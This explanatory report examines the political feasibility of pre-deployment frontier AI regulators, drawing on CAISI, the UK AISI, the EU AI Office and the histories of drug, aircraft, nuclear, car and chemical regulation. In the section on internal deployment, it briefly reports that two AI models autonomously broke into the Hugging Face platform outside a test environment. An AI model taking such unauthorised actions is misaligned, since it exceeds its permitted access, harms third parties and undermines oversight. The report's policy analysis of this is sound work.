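# Political feasibility of AI safety regulators that act before deployment, and the obstacles they face

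## What is a pre-deployment AI safety regulator?

A pre-deployment AI safety regulator is a public body that sets safety requirements for frontier AI models, checks whether a model meets them before deployment, and enforces them. Deployment usually means release to the public, but in some proposals it also includes the developer's use of the model inside its own company. Frontier models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A few companies develop them, and the leading ones are American.

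Governments already control some other products this way. A drug company in the United States, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Government scientists test some AI models before release, but as of December 2026 no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model.

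One body need not hold all three powers. A legislature or a standards body can write the requirements, an outside laboratory can run the tests, and an agency can impose the penalties. Some proposals assign the checking to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government authorises to judge whether a developer meets safety requirements.

Giving two of the powers to one official has drawn criticism. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified threshold of cyber capability for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu objected, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that no outside expert can catch an error. She proposed having federally funded research centres do the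 assessments and leaving the final decision to the agencies.

### The 2023 proposal

Much of the current debate goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a July 2023 white paper by 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The basic idea was older. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, dates proposals for an FDA-style AI agency to 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency two months before the paper came out. *Frontier AI Regulation* added an argument for treating frontier models differently from other software, and a list of the parts a regulator would need.

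The argument for regulating AI before deployment starts from three problems. First, dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills sometimes improve suddenly, and users keep finding new ones after release. Second, safeguards are unreliable, because people keep discovering ways around a model's refusals. Third, capabilities spread. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its LLaMA model, and within about a week people had posted them on public websites. If all three problems are real, a fine after the harm may come too late, since nobody can recall copies already in circulation.

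The first problem is a reason for the proposal, but it also limits what testing can achieve. If dangerous capabilities can escape detection, a model that passes its tests may still have them. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods, and they wanted regulators to keep monitoring models after release.

The regulator described in the paper has three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards. Under an initial set, developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, bring in outside experts, decide whether and how to release the model based on the assessed risk, and reassess when new information arrives. The second is registration and reporting, so that officials know what companies are developing. The third is a way of securing compliance. The options range from voluntary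 certification, through an authority that can fine companies or shut them out of the market, to a licence that companies would need before releasing a model, or perhaps even before developing one.

The paper supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. It warns that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also warns that hasty rules could entrench a poor understanding of the technology, and that an agency without enough expertise would be open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the industry it regulates.

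### A ladder of government power

People who say they favour "pre-deployment testing" can mean anything from a voluntary request to look at a model to a licence requirement. The table sorts the possibilities by how much legal power the government holds.

| Rung | What the government can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary early access | Test a model that the developer offers | Nothing |
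| Mandatory notification | Learn which models exist and what their developers report about them | Register or file reports |
| Mandatory testing or audit | Examine the model, or have an auditor do so | Provide access and evidence |
| Blocking power | Delay, restrict or prohibit a release | Obey an order if one comes |
| Licence for every covered release | Withhold permission | Wait for permission |

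California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is an example of notification. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), developers must send the state confidential risk summaries but not the underlying test data, and no independent party verifies the summaries.

If officials do nothing, a developer can release its model when the regulator only has blocking power, but not when release requires a licence. An understaffed agency with blocking power will therefore miss problems, while an understaffed licensing agency will build up a backlog of applications. A government could also license the company without testing each of its models. When permission does depend on product tests, the usual term is approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as minimum experimental requirements combined with a government licence that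 depends at least partly on those experiments.

Three existing bodies matter most for what follows.

**CAISI**, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides the weakest form of pre-deployment oversight. Part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

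**The UK AISI**, the AI Security Institute that Britain set up in November 2023, is at the same level. It tests advanced models before release and researches their risks, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator".

**The EU AI Office**, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, is on the third rung and partly on the fourth. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can evaluate models before release and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect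 AI models, block market access*). It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). These powers still fall well short of a licensing system, because companies don't have to wait for the Office's approval.

The ladder ranks legal powers, but practice can differ from the law. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access was restored after 17 days. The request had no statutory basis, yet it interrupted an allied government's testing. When companies wait for government consent that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing, which can give a body on the lowest rung more influence than its rank suggests.

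### Why some proposals reach back to training and internal use

Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons to think that a model can be dangerous before its public release, when a rule that applies only on release day would not yet cover it. Thieves can steal a model before release. Companies use models internally and try them on small groups first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be sold, because the developer wants to use them to produce other things.

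That last possibility has become less hypothetical as companies hand more of their own research to AI. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. A public release produces outside evidence, such as user complaints, press coverage and independent research, but outsiders learn about internal use only if the company discloses it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026),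 an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Existing laws may already cover some of this. The 2025 primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that in most cases "deploy" can be legally interpreted to mean more than public or commercial release. But a broad definition helps little unless enforcement is equally broad. Kwon and Casper found that one federal bill directs evaluators to look for loss-of-control scenarios, but its penalties apply only once a company releases the system externally.

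The most ambitious designs add an approval step before the model exists. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out two approval gates, one for large-scale training and one for deployment. There are precedents for regulating at the development stage. US law requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspections. Before training there is no model to test, but a regulator can judge the developer's security against theft, its risk assessment and its internal procedures. Anderljung and colleagues envisaged roughly this kind of review for a development licence. Internal use is difficult to regulate for a different reason. Developers can keep modifying a system that only their own staff use, so there is no obvious date for an inspection.

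### Three tests of political feasibility

Whether such a regulator is politically feasible is really three questions, and a proposal can do well on one and badly on another.

*Can a government enact it?* Someone with the authority to create the body has to do so, over whatever opposition the proposal attracts.

To be effective, a pre-deployment regulator needs staff who understand frontier models, access to those models, and tests good enough to base a decision on. An agency with broad powers but poor tests would delay safe models and approve dangerous ones. The AI Now Institute has warned of "check-box certification", in which companies meet the formal requirements of a review and do little else.

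A pre-deployment regulator may not last once it is created. Governments change, courts strike down rules, budgets shrink, and companies that cooperated one year may stop the next. Even an agency that keeps its powers can lose the will to use them through capture by the industry it regulates.

The UK AISI shows that a body can be created and work without being durable. Britain set it up without legislation, and it works, at least as a testing body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release evaluations. Its record on durability is poor because its access depended on the goodwill of foreign companies, and the White House proved able to interrupt that access.

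### Veto points, and why weak bodies come first

A veto point is a stage at which one person or group can stop a proposal from becoming law. An American bill usually needs approval from a committee in each chamber, the House, the Senate (where most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to proceed), and the president. Failure at any one stage is normally enough to stop the bill.

At each stage, the people in charge compare the bill with current law. A voluntary testing office imposes little on them, so few have a strong reason to oppose it. If the bill adds compulsory audits, some will object to the burden on companies. If it adds a licence, others will object to the delay or to giving any agency so much discretion. Even small losses of support compound across stages. To use invented numbers, a weak bill with an 80% chance at each of five independent stages has an overall chance of 0.8⁵, or about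 33%. A stronger bill with a 60% chance at each stage has an overall chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Real stages are not independent, because a president's support or a public scandal can shift the chances at all of them together. This is one reason strong laws sometimes pass.

Executive action avoids most of these stages, but it cannot by itself supply powers that need a statute. Executive proposals in 2026 also became weaker over time. In early May, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) cited reports that the Trump administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models. A draft order later that month proposed voluntary government prescreening, and the president postponed the signing hours before the ceremony (The Washington Times, 2026). One section of the order he signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and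 Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The order explicitly bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Britain has fewer veto points, because a government with a Commons majority can usually pass its own bills. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers tabled a clause that would give them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the clause passes, Britain could move directly from the first rung to the third.

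Veto points also make a law harder to repeal once it exists. A later president can revoke an executive order without Congress, but abolishing an agency that Congress created by statute requires a repeal bill to pass every stage the original bill did. This protection is incomplete, because Congress can leave an agency's legal powers in place and cut the money for its inspectors.

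## How did drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators gain the power to approve products?

Congress has several times given an agency control over products before they go on sale, despite the veto points that such a bill must pass. The regulators cited most often in the AI debate gained this power in different ways. The FDA gained it in two stages, each after a drug disaster. Aviation companies asked for federal inspection. Nuclear licensing began when the government opened up a technology it had monopolised. Car makers and chemical companies faced similar campaigns but ended up with weaker rules, so their cases help explain why the other industries became subject to stronger ones.

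### Drugs: two disasters and two laws

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials go to court against adulterated or misbranded products. According to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), the law set no positive requirements for manufacturers. A company could sell a new medicine without testing it or telling anyone. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, attribute even this modest law to a mix of public concern, firms seeking an advantage over competitors, and campaigning by officials and journalists.

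In early 1933 the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, got permission to draft a replacement law (Junod 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*). His staff assembled an exhibit of dangerous or fraudulent products, all of them legal, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a tonic containing radium. Women's groups took up the cause. Senate committees held hearings on three successive bills between December 1933 and March 1935, and a House subcommittee spent much of the summer of 1935 on the subject. By 1937 the bill had stalled.

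That September the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid version of a drug that doctors already used against streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the 240 gallons in circulation. They recovered all but about six gallons, which killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children. (Junod gives 107 deaths, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical history, gives 105.)

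Massengill had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. The company paid a fine of $26,000, and its owner denied any responsibility.

The deaths got the bill moving and changed what was in it. The reforms that the FDA had been seeking since 1933 included food standards, factory inspections, and control of cosmetics, medical devices and advertising. After the Elixir deaths, the drafters added a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug to be safe before selling it. Some senators still resisted the bill. According to a story Junod found in the papers of Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, a rumour that Shirley Temple might play a poisoned child in a film infuriated one of the last holdouts. Lamb suspected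 that someone had invented the film to pressure Congress. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, five years after the drafting began.

The law required a company to file an application before selling a drug, but the company could then sell it if the agency did nothing for 60 days. On the ladder in the previous section, this was mandatory notification plus blocking power, not yet a licence. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, describes the result as pre-market approval, which suggests a stronger law than this.

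The second stage began in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements misled them. According to *Orphans in the Market*, his original bill lacked enough support in the Senate. Meanwhile, Richardson-Merrell had applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer handling the application, kept asking for better safety data, and each request restarted the 60-day review period.

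Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The drug also reached Americans, because the law let companies hand out experimental drugs with little supervision. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Richardson-Merrell had distributed over 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 later reported having deformed infants. In July 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press in order to revive his drug bill. Both chambers passed a revised version unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

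Provisions written by FDA staff had replaced the price controls, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the agency approved it. This was full approval regulation, and it came 56 years after the first federal drug law.

The 1962 rules only partly addressed the harm that prompted them. Closer supervision of drug trials responded to what Richardson-Merrell had done, but requiring proof of effectiveness did not address thalidomide's danger, which was a matter of safety, and Kelsey had already kept the drug off the market under the old law. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that myths about the FDA's role led the agency to obstruct many beneficial drugs for decades. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical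 research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, so the usual animal tests would have missed it. Average annual approvals of new single drugs fell from 46.2 before the 1962 amendments to 15.7 in the following decade. We can't tell from that drop alone whether patients lost good medicines or avoided useless ones, but it does mean that a law passed in a hurry can have lasting drawbacks even when its supporters were right about the danger.

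### Aircraft: an industry that wanted inspectors

Fatal accidents were routine in early aviation, and they kept customers away. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History* says that industry leaders urged Congress to act because they thought the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. A 1925 law allowed the Post Office to hire private airlines to carry mail, which gave the carriers hope of a steady income. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, some opponents of federal regulation distrusted government interference, and others wanted to leave the matter to the states. President Coolidge appointed a board, which favoured federal regulation, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots and issue airworthiness certificates for aircraft.

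The famous disasters came afterwards. A 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and another in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting. Congress responded in 1938 by creating an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority and a board to investigate accidents. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Senator Mike Monroney introduced his bill to create the FAA nearly two years later, on 21 May 1958, although the collision is often described as the agency's founding event. Civilian and military aircraft had collided twice that spring, most recently the day before he introduced the bill. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

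Once there was a bill, the 1958 Act took three months to pass. It gave responsibility for air safety and air traffic to one independent agency. The Grand Canyon collision cannot explain why aircraft need certificates, because that rule was already 30 years old. The approval power came from an industry that needed passengers to trust it.

### Nuclear power: permission to enter a state monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a virtual monopoly on nuclear power, run by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A new Act in 1954 let private firms in but required them to have a licence, so regulators never had to restrict an existing free market. A company got a construction permit if its safety analysis satisfied the AEC, and an operating licence once the finished plant met the requirements. Industry welcomed the change because it gave firms access to technical information and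 a possible new market.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 without an accident prompting it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000) attributes the Act mostly to the desire to keep America's lead over other countries, especially the Soviet Union. That urgency shaped the role of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which the Act required both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the great benefit of nuclear power would be "killed aborning" by unnecessary rules.

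In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, Fermi 1, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts concluded that they did not have enough information to assure it that the reactor would be safe there, but the AEC issued a conditional construction permit anyway. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC also withheld the experts' report from its congressional oversight committee and the governor of Michigan, and its chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review.

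In 1970 and 1971, engineers ran small-scale tests of the emergency system for cooling a reactor core after a leak. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The test rig differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the result quiet, then published interim rules before its own task force had finished. Walker thinks this haste lent credibility to critics who said the AEC put promoting nuclear power before safety.

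By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) job of promoting nuclear power from its job of regulating it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. The opportunity came because the Nixon administration had proposed a new energy research agency in 1973, and the oil embargo that autumn made energy policy urgent. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974, created that agency out of much of the AEC and gave the licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The accident at Three Mile Island, which melted about half of a reactor's core, came more than four years later.

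The new commission has had to defend its position ever since. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how it survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, and *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) traces efforts to reform it from 1979 to the present.

### Cars and chemicals: agencies without a veto

Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused car makers of selling dangerously designed cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Road crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed both chambers with no opposing votes and became law that September.

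Yet unanimous votes did not produce an approval system. The government writes vehicle safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. When a maker of tow-truck bodies complained in November 1971 that there was no record of the department approving his lamps, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replied that it "does not 'approve' vehicles or equipment". NHTSA can test cars already on sale and seek a recall if they fail.

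Chemical regulation took longer. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality recommended a law in 1971, and both chambers of Congress passed versions in the next two years, but they could not agree on how much screening to require before production. A run of contamination scandals, including industrial PCBs in the Hudson River and a flame retardant in Michigan's cattle feed, helped to end the deadlock. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and allowed them to begin production if the EPA did nothing.

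The law also left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. To order tests, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. In 1989 it banned most uses of asbestos after ten years of work, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Congress partly fixed the law in 2016 by requiring the EPA to make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture. The chemical industry backed the reform, partly because states had begun writing their own rules and companies preferred one national system. Food manufacturers had sought a uniform federal rule on package weights in 1913 for the same reason.

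### Testing three theories of reform

The table leaves out the aviation law of 1958 and the nuclear law of 1974, because they reorganised approval powers that already existed.

| Law | Visible harm beforehand | First proposal to law | Before a new product enters use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 1926 | Frequent crashes | Several years | Government certificate |
| Drugs, 1938 | Over 100 deaths in 1937 | 5 years | Application, with 60 days for the FDA to object |
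| Nuclear, 1954 | None | About a year | Government licence |
| Drugs, 1962 | Thalidomide births, mostly abroad | 18 months after the bill | Government approval |
| Cars, 1966 | About 50,000 deaths a year | 6 months | Maker's own certification |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Several contamination cases | 5 years | Notice, with 90 days for the EPA to object |
| Chemicals, 2016 | No single event | 11 years | Government finding |

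*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, describes a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, with harm that is concentrated in a place or community and comes to the attention of the public and officials at about the same time. The Elixir deaths fit this description well. They can be compared with injuries from other drugs that happened under the same law, while the same bill was before Congress. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for years, and that cinchophen was destroying patients' livers. Those injuries came one at a time, and the bill didn't move.

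In Birkland's cases, disasters mattered more where an organised group of experts already had a policy to promote, as with earthquakes, and less where there was no such group, as with hurricanes. He did not claim that disasters are enough on their own, and the two-year gap after the Grand Canyon collision is consistent with that. The nuclear licence of 1954 is harder to explain with any theory based on disasters, because no disaster preceded it.

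According to Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, scholars commonly say that regulation follows tragedy, an idea that competes with the theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. They note that the supposed tragedies include books, gas leaks and slow epidemics. This category is so broad that it is easy to find a tragedy before almost any law.

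John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains the timing differently. Problems, policy proposals and political conditions develop separately, he argued, and major change becomes possible when they briefly come together in a "policy window". Someone must have a proposal ready, though it may have been written for another purpose. Kefauver had a bill about drug prices when thalidomide made the news, and it became a law about safety and effectiveness. The 1974 breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission also fits, because the energy crisis created the opportunity to pass the safety reform. But Kingdon's theory fits nearly everything once the outcome is known, and a window that produced no law tends to go unnoticed. The theory is therefore more useful as a reason for reformers to have a draft ready than as a way to predict when they will need it.

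In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson classified laws by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. When a law would impose costs on a few companies and spread small benefits over millions of people, the companies have much more reason to organise than the public does. Wilson expected such laws to need an entrepreneur who can rouse public anger, usually with the help of a scandal. Campbell, Kefauver and Nader all played this part. The 1926 aviation law and the 1954 nuclear power law belong in another of his categories, because the companies themselves stood to gain a great deal. These are the two product-approval laws that passed without a triggering disaster, which is good evidence for Wilson's theory.

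His theory doesn't explain why drug companies ended up needing approval while car makers certify their own cars, when both industries faced concentrated costs and angry voters. One likely reason is the kind of harm. A few simple animal tests would have exposed the Elixir, so a testing requirement was the obvious remedy. Car crashes have many causes, including drivers and roads, and no single test before sale would have prevented most of them.

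It also mattered how established the agency was. In 1937 the FDA had three decades of experience, a national field force and a bill in Congress, and in 1962 its staff wrote the safety provisions that went into Kefauver's bill. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, emphasises how FDA officials used such openings to expand their influence. By contrast, the 1966 Act had to set up a new safety agency, and the EPA was less than six years old when it got its chemicals law. Frontier AI in 2026 is somewhere in between, with draft bills and a government testing office, CAISI, that has no field inspectors and has never enforced anything.

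### The problem with learning from famous cases

These histories are popular because they end with a regulator, but they are little evidence of the chances of an agency that does not yet exist, since they leave out the proposals that met resistance and failed. For example, AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes Andrew Tutt, an early advocate of an FDA for algorithms, who correctly observed that the FDA met resistance at every stage and still became a permanent institution.

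Estimating those chances would require starting with every widely reported technological disaster, including those after which Congress held hearings and did nothing. The two weaker cases in this section reduce the selection bias only slightly, because they also ended in national laws. The record is also biased because much of it comes from the agencies' own historians, who know the archives well but are writing about institutions that survived.

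The 1938 Act offers a better comparison, because Congress dealt with several products in one law, under one agency, after one disaster. New drugs had to pass a safety review before sale. Cosmetics came under federal control for the first time but needed no approval, despite the injuries caused by the eyelash dye. According to Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the riskiest medical devices did not need pre-market approval until amendments passed in 1976, and most foods still don't need it. After the disaster, Congress required review for the kind of product that had caused it and for almost nothing else. If AI followed the same pattern, a catastrophe caused by AI-assisted hacking might lead to compulsory tests of cyber capabilities while leaving biological risks to voluntary agreements.

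## How well do those comparisons fit AI?

The history of these agencies shows how they won their powers, but not whether the same powers would work on AI. Some influential people think they would. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that future models should be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A month later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for a regulator like the FAA in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He named cars, airplanes and drugs as the best comparisons, though cars need no government approval before they go on sale.

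### What approval regulation takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell wrote *An FDA for AI?* because they thought the debate relied on vague metaphors. In their account, companies test more when a veto is tied to required tests, because the agency usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself. Drug makers also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich company has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next one. This incentive should carry over well to AI, since the leading developers also depend on a stream of new releases.

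Other parts of the drug system are harder to copy. FDA officials know what the product is, because it is a molecule. They know who is developing it, because companies register their trials and hospitals help run them. They mostly know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often it happens through trials with enough patients. Secret sales are difficult because insurers pay only for drugs on their lists.

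An AI model is easier to change than a drug. A developer or customer can train it further, or connect it to software that lets it take actions, and either change can alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new approval. These changes also make evidence harder to pool. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but two businesses that started with the same AI model may be running systems that behave differently.

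Uncertainty about harm is a more serious problem. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, experts can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, experts may not even be able to list all the outcomes. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers, too, can only try what someone has thought of. But Carpenter and Ezell also reject the opposite mistake of imagining the end of the world and concluding that the strictest possible rule must be right.

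A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but an AI model can also harm people who have never used it, including people in other countries. Strict AI rules in one country therefore protect its residents less than strict drug rules do, and Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine.

Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Enforcement has an advantage with AI because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice an unreported project. Having few frontier developers also helps, although cheaper training could increase their number.

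Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that officials could use lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, to learn how to define a model and which tests are useful. The FDA also approves many drugs based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. An AI equivalent would be a test result that reliably predicts real-world harm. They admit that the flaw in learning gradually is that the worst accidents may be hard to recover from.

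Some of these gaps exist only because nobody has regulated the industry. A law can define a "new model", as drug law defined a "new drug", and make companies register, but it cannot supply a complete list of the ways a model might cause a catastrophe.

### Which comes first, the rule or the evidence?

The AI Now Institute leans towards seeing any lack of good AI tests as a reason to start requiring approval rather than a reason to wait. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Approval rules could give AI companies a similar reason, since they now have little to gain from publishing evidence against their own products.

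The history of drug regulation only partly supports this. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards grew alongside advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, many of which came from outside the agency. A rule can make companies pay for evidence, but judging whether that evidence is good still requires scientific knowledge.

AI Now itself thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on. An official can ask whether a diagnostic tool works on patients, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list, and its developer may make no specific claim to check. For those models, AI Now suggests looking at how governments supervise banks. It neither endorses nor rejects a new AI agency.

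*Safe before sale*, a 2023 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, puts the main approval gate at the general-purpose model and a second gate at high-risk applications. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and a comparison with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote the report, told Tech Policy Press that giving the UK AISI early access left the government to find the dangers, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe. The Institute accepts that device regulation was designed for products with narrow uses and may miss unexpected capabilities.

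The Institute is right to focus on the model itself for the harms that most worry supporters of approval. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack will not submit an application for review, so a regulator would have to act on the model. However, the evidence is also weakest at that level.

### Borrowing the aircraft procedure

*Certified Safe* tries to get around the lack of standard tests by having the regulator and the developer agree on them for each model. It adapts type certification, the FAA's process for approving a new aircraft design. (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also uses the FAA as its model for certification, but looks to the FDA for ways to control development.)

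The scheme covers any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. Before training, the developer submits the design, a timetable, and its safety and security measures. It also forecasts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. At each point, it tests a saved copy against the forecast. If the model is much more capable than expected, a board of officials and outside experts can pause the training.

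During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for that particular model, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. This saves time, because training takes months anyway. If the finished model passes, the developer may release it under stated conditions.

The forecasts are useful even if nobody knows every danger in advance, because a developer's inability to predict its own model's abilities gives officials a reason for caution. The list of requirements is harder to adapt to AI. Aircraft rules are exact. For example, after takeoff, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from a height of 400 feet. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. *Certified Safe* calls for AI requirements that are also specific and comprehensive, but it does not propose a set.

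Aviation engineers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. But according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

The computing threshold could also become outdated. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that a model with 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. If that trend continues, dangerous models will eventually fall below a fixed threshold.

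### The cost of making people wait

Opponents of approval often point to "drug lag", the extra time patients wait for a medicine because of strict approval rules. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, uses the heart drug propranolol as its main example. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay says this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, but it does not name the studies behind the figure.

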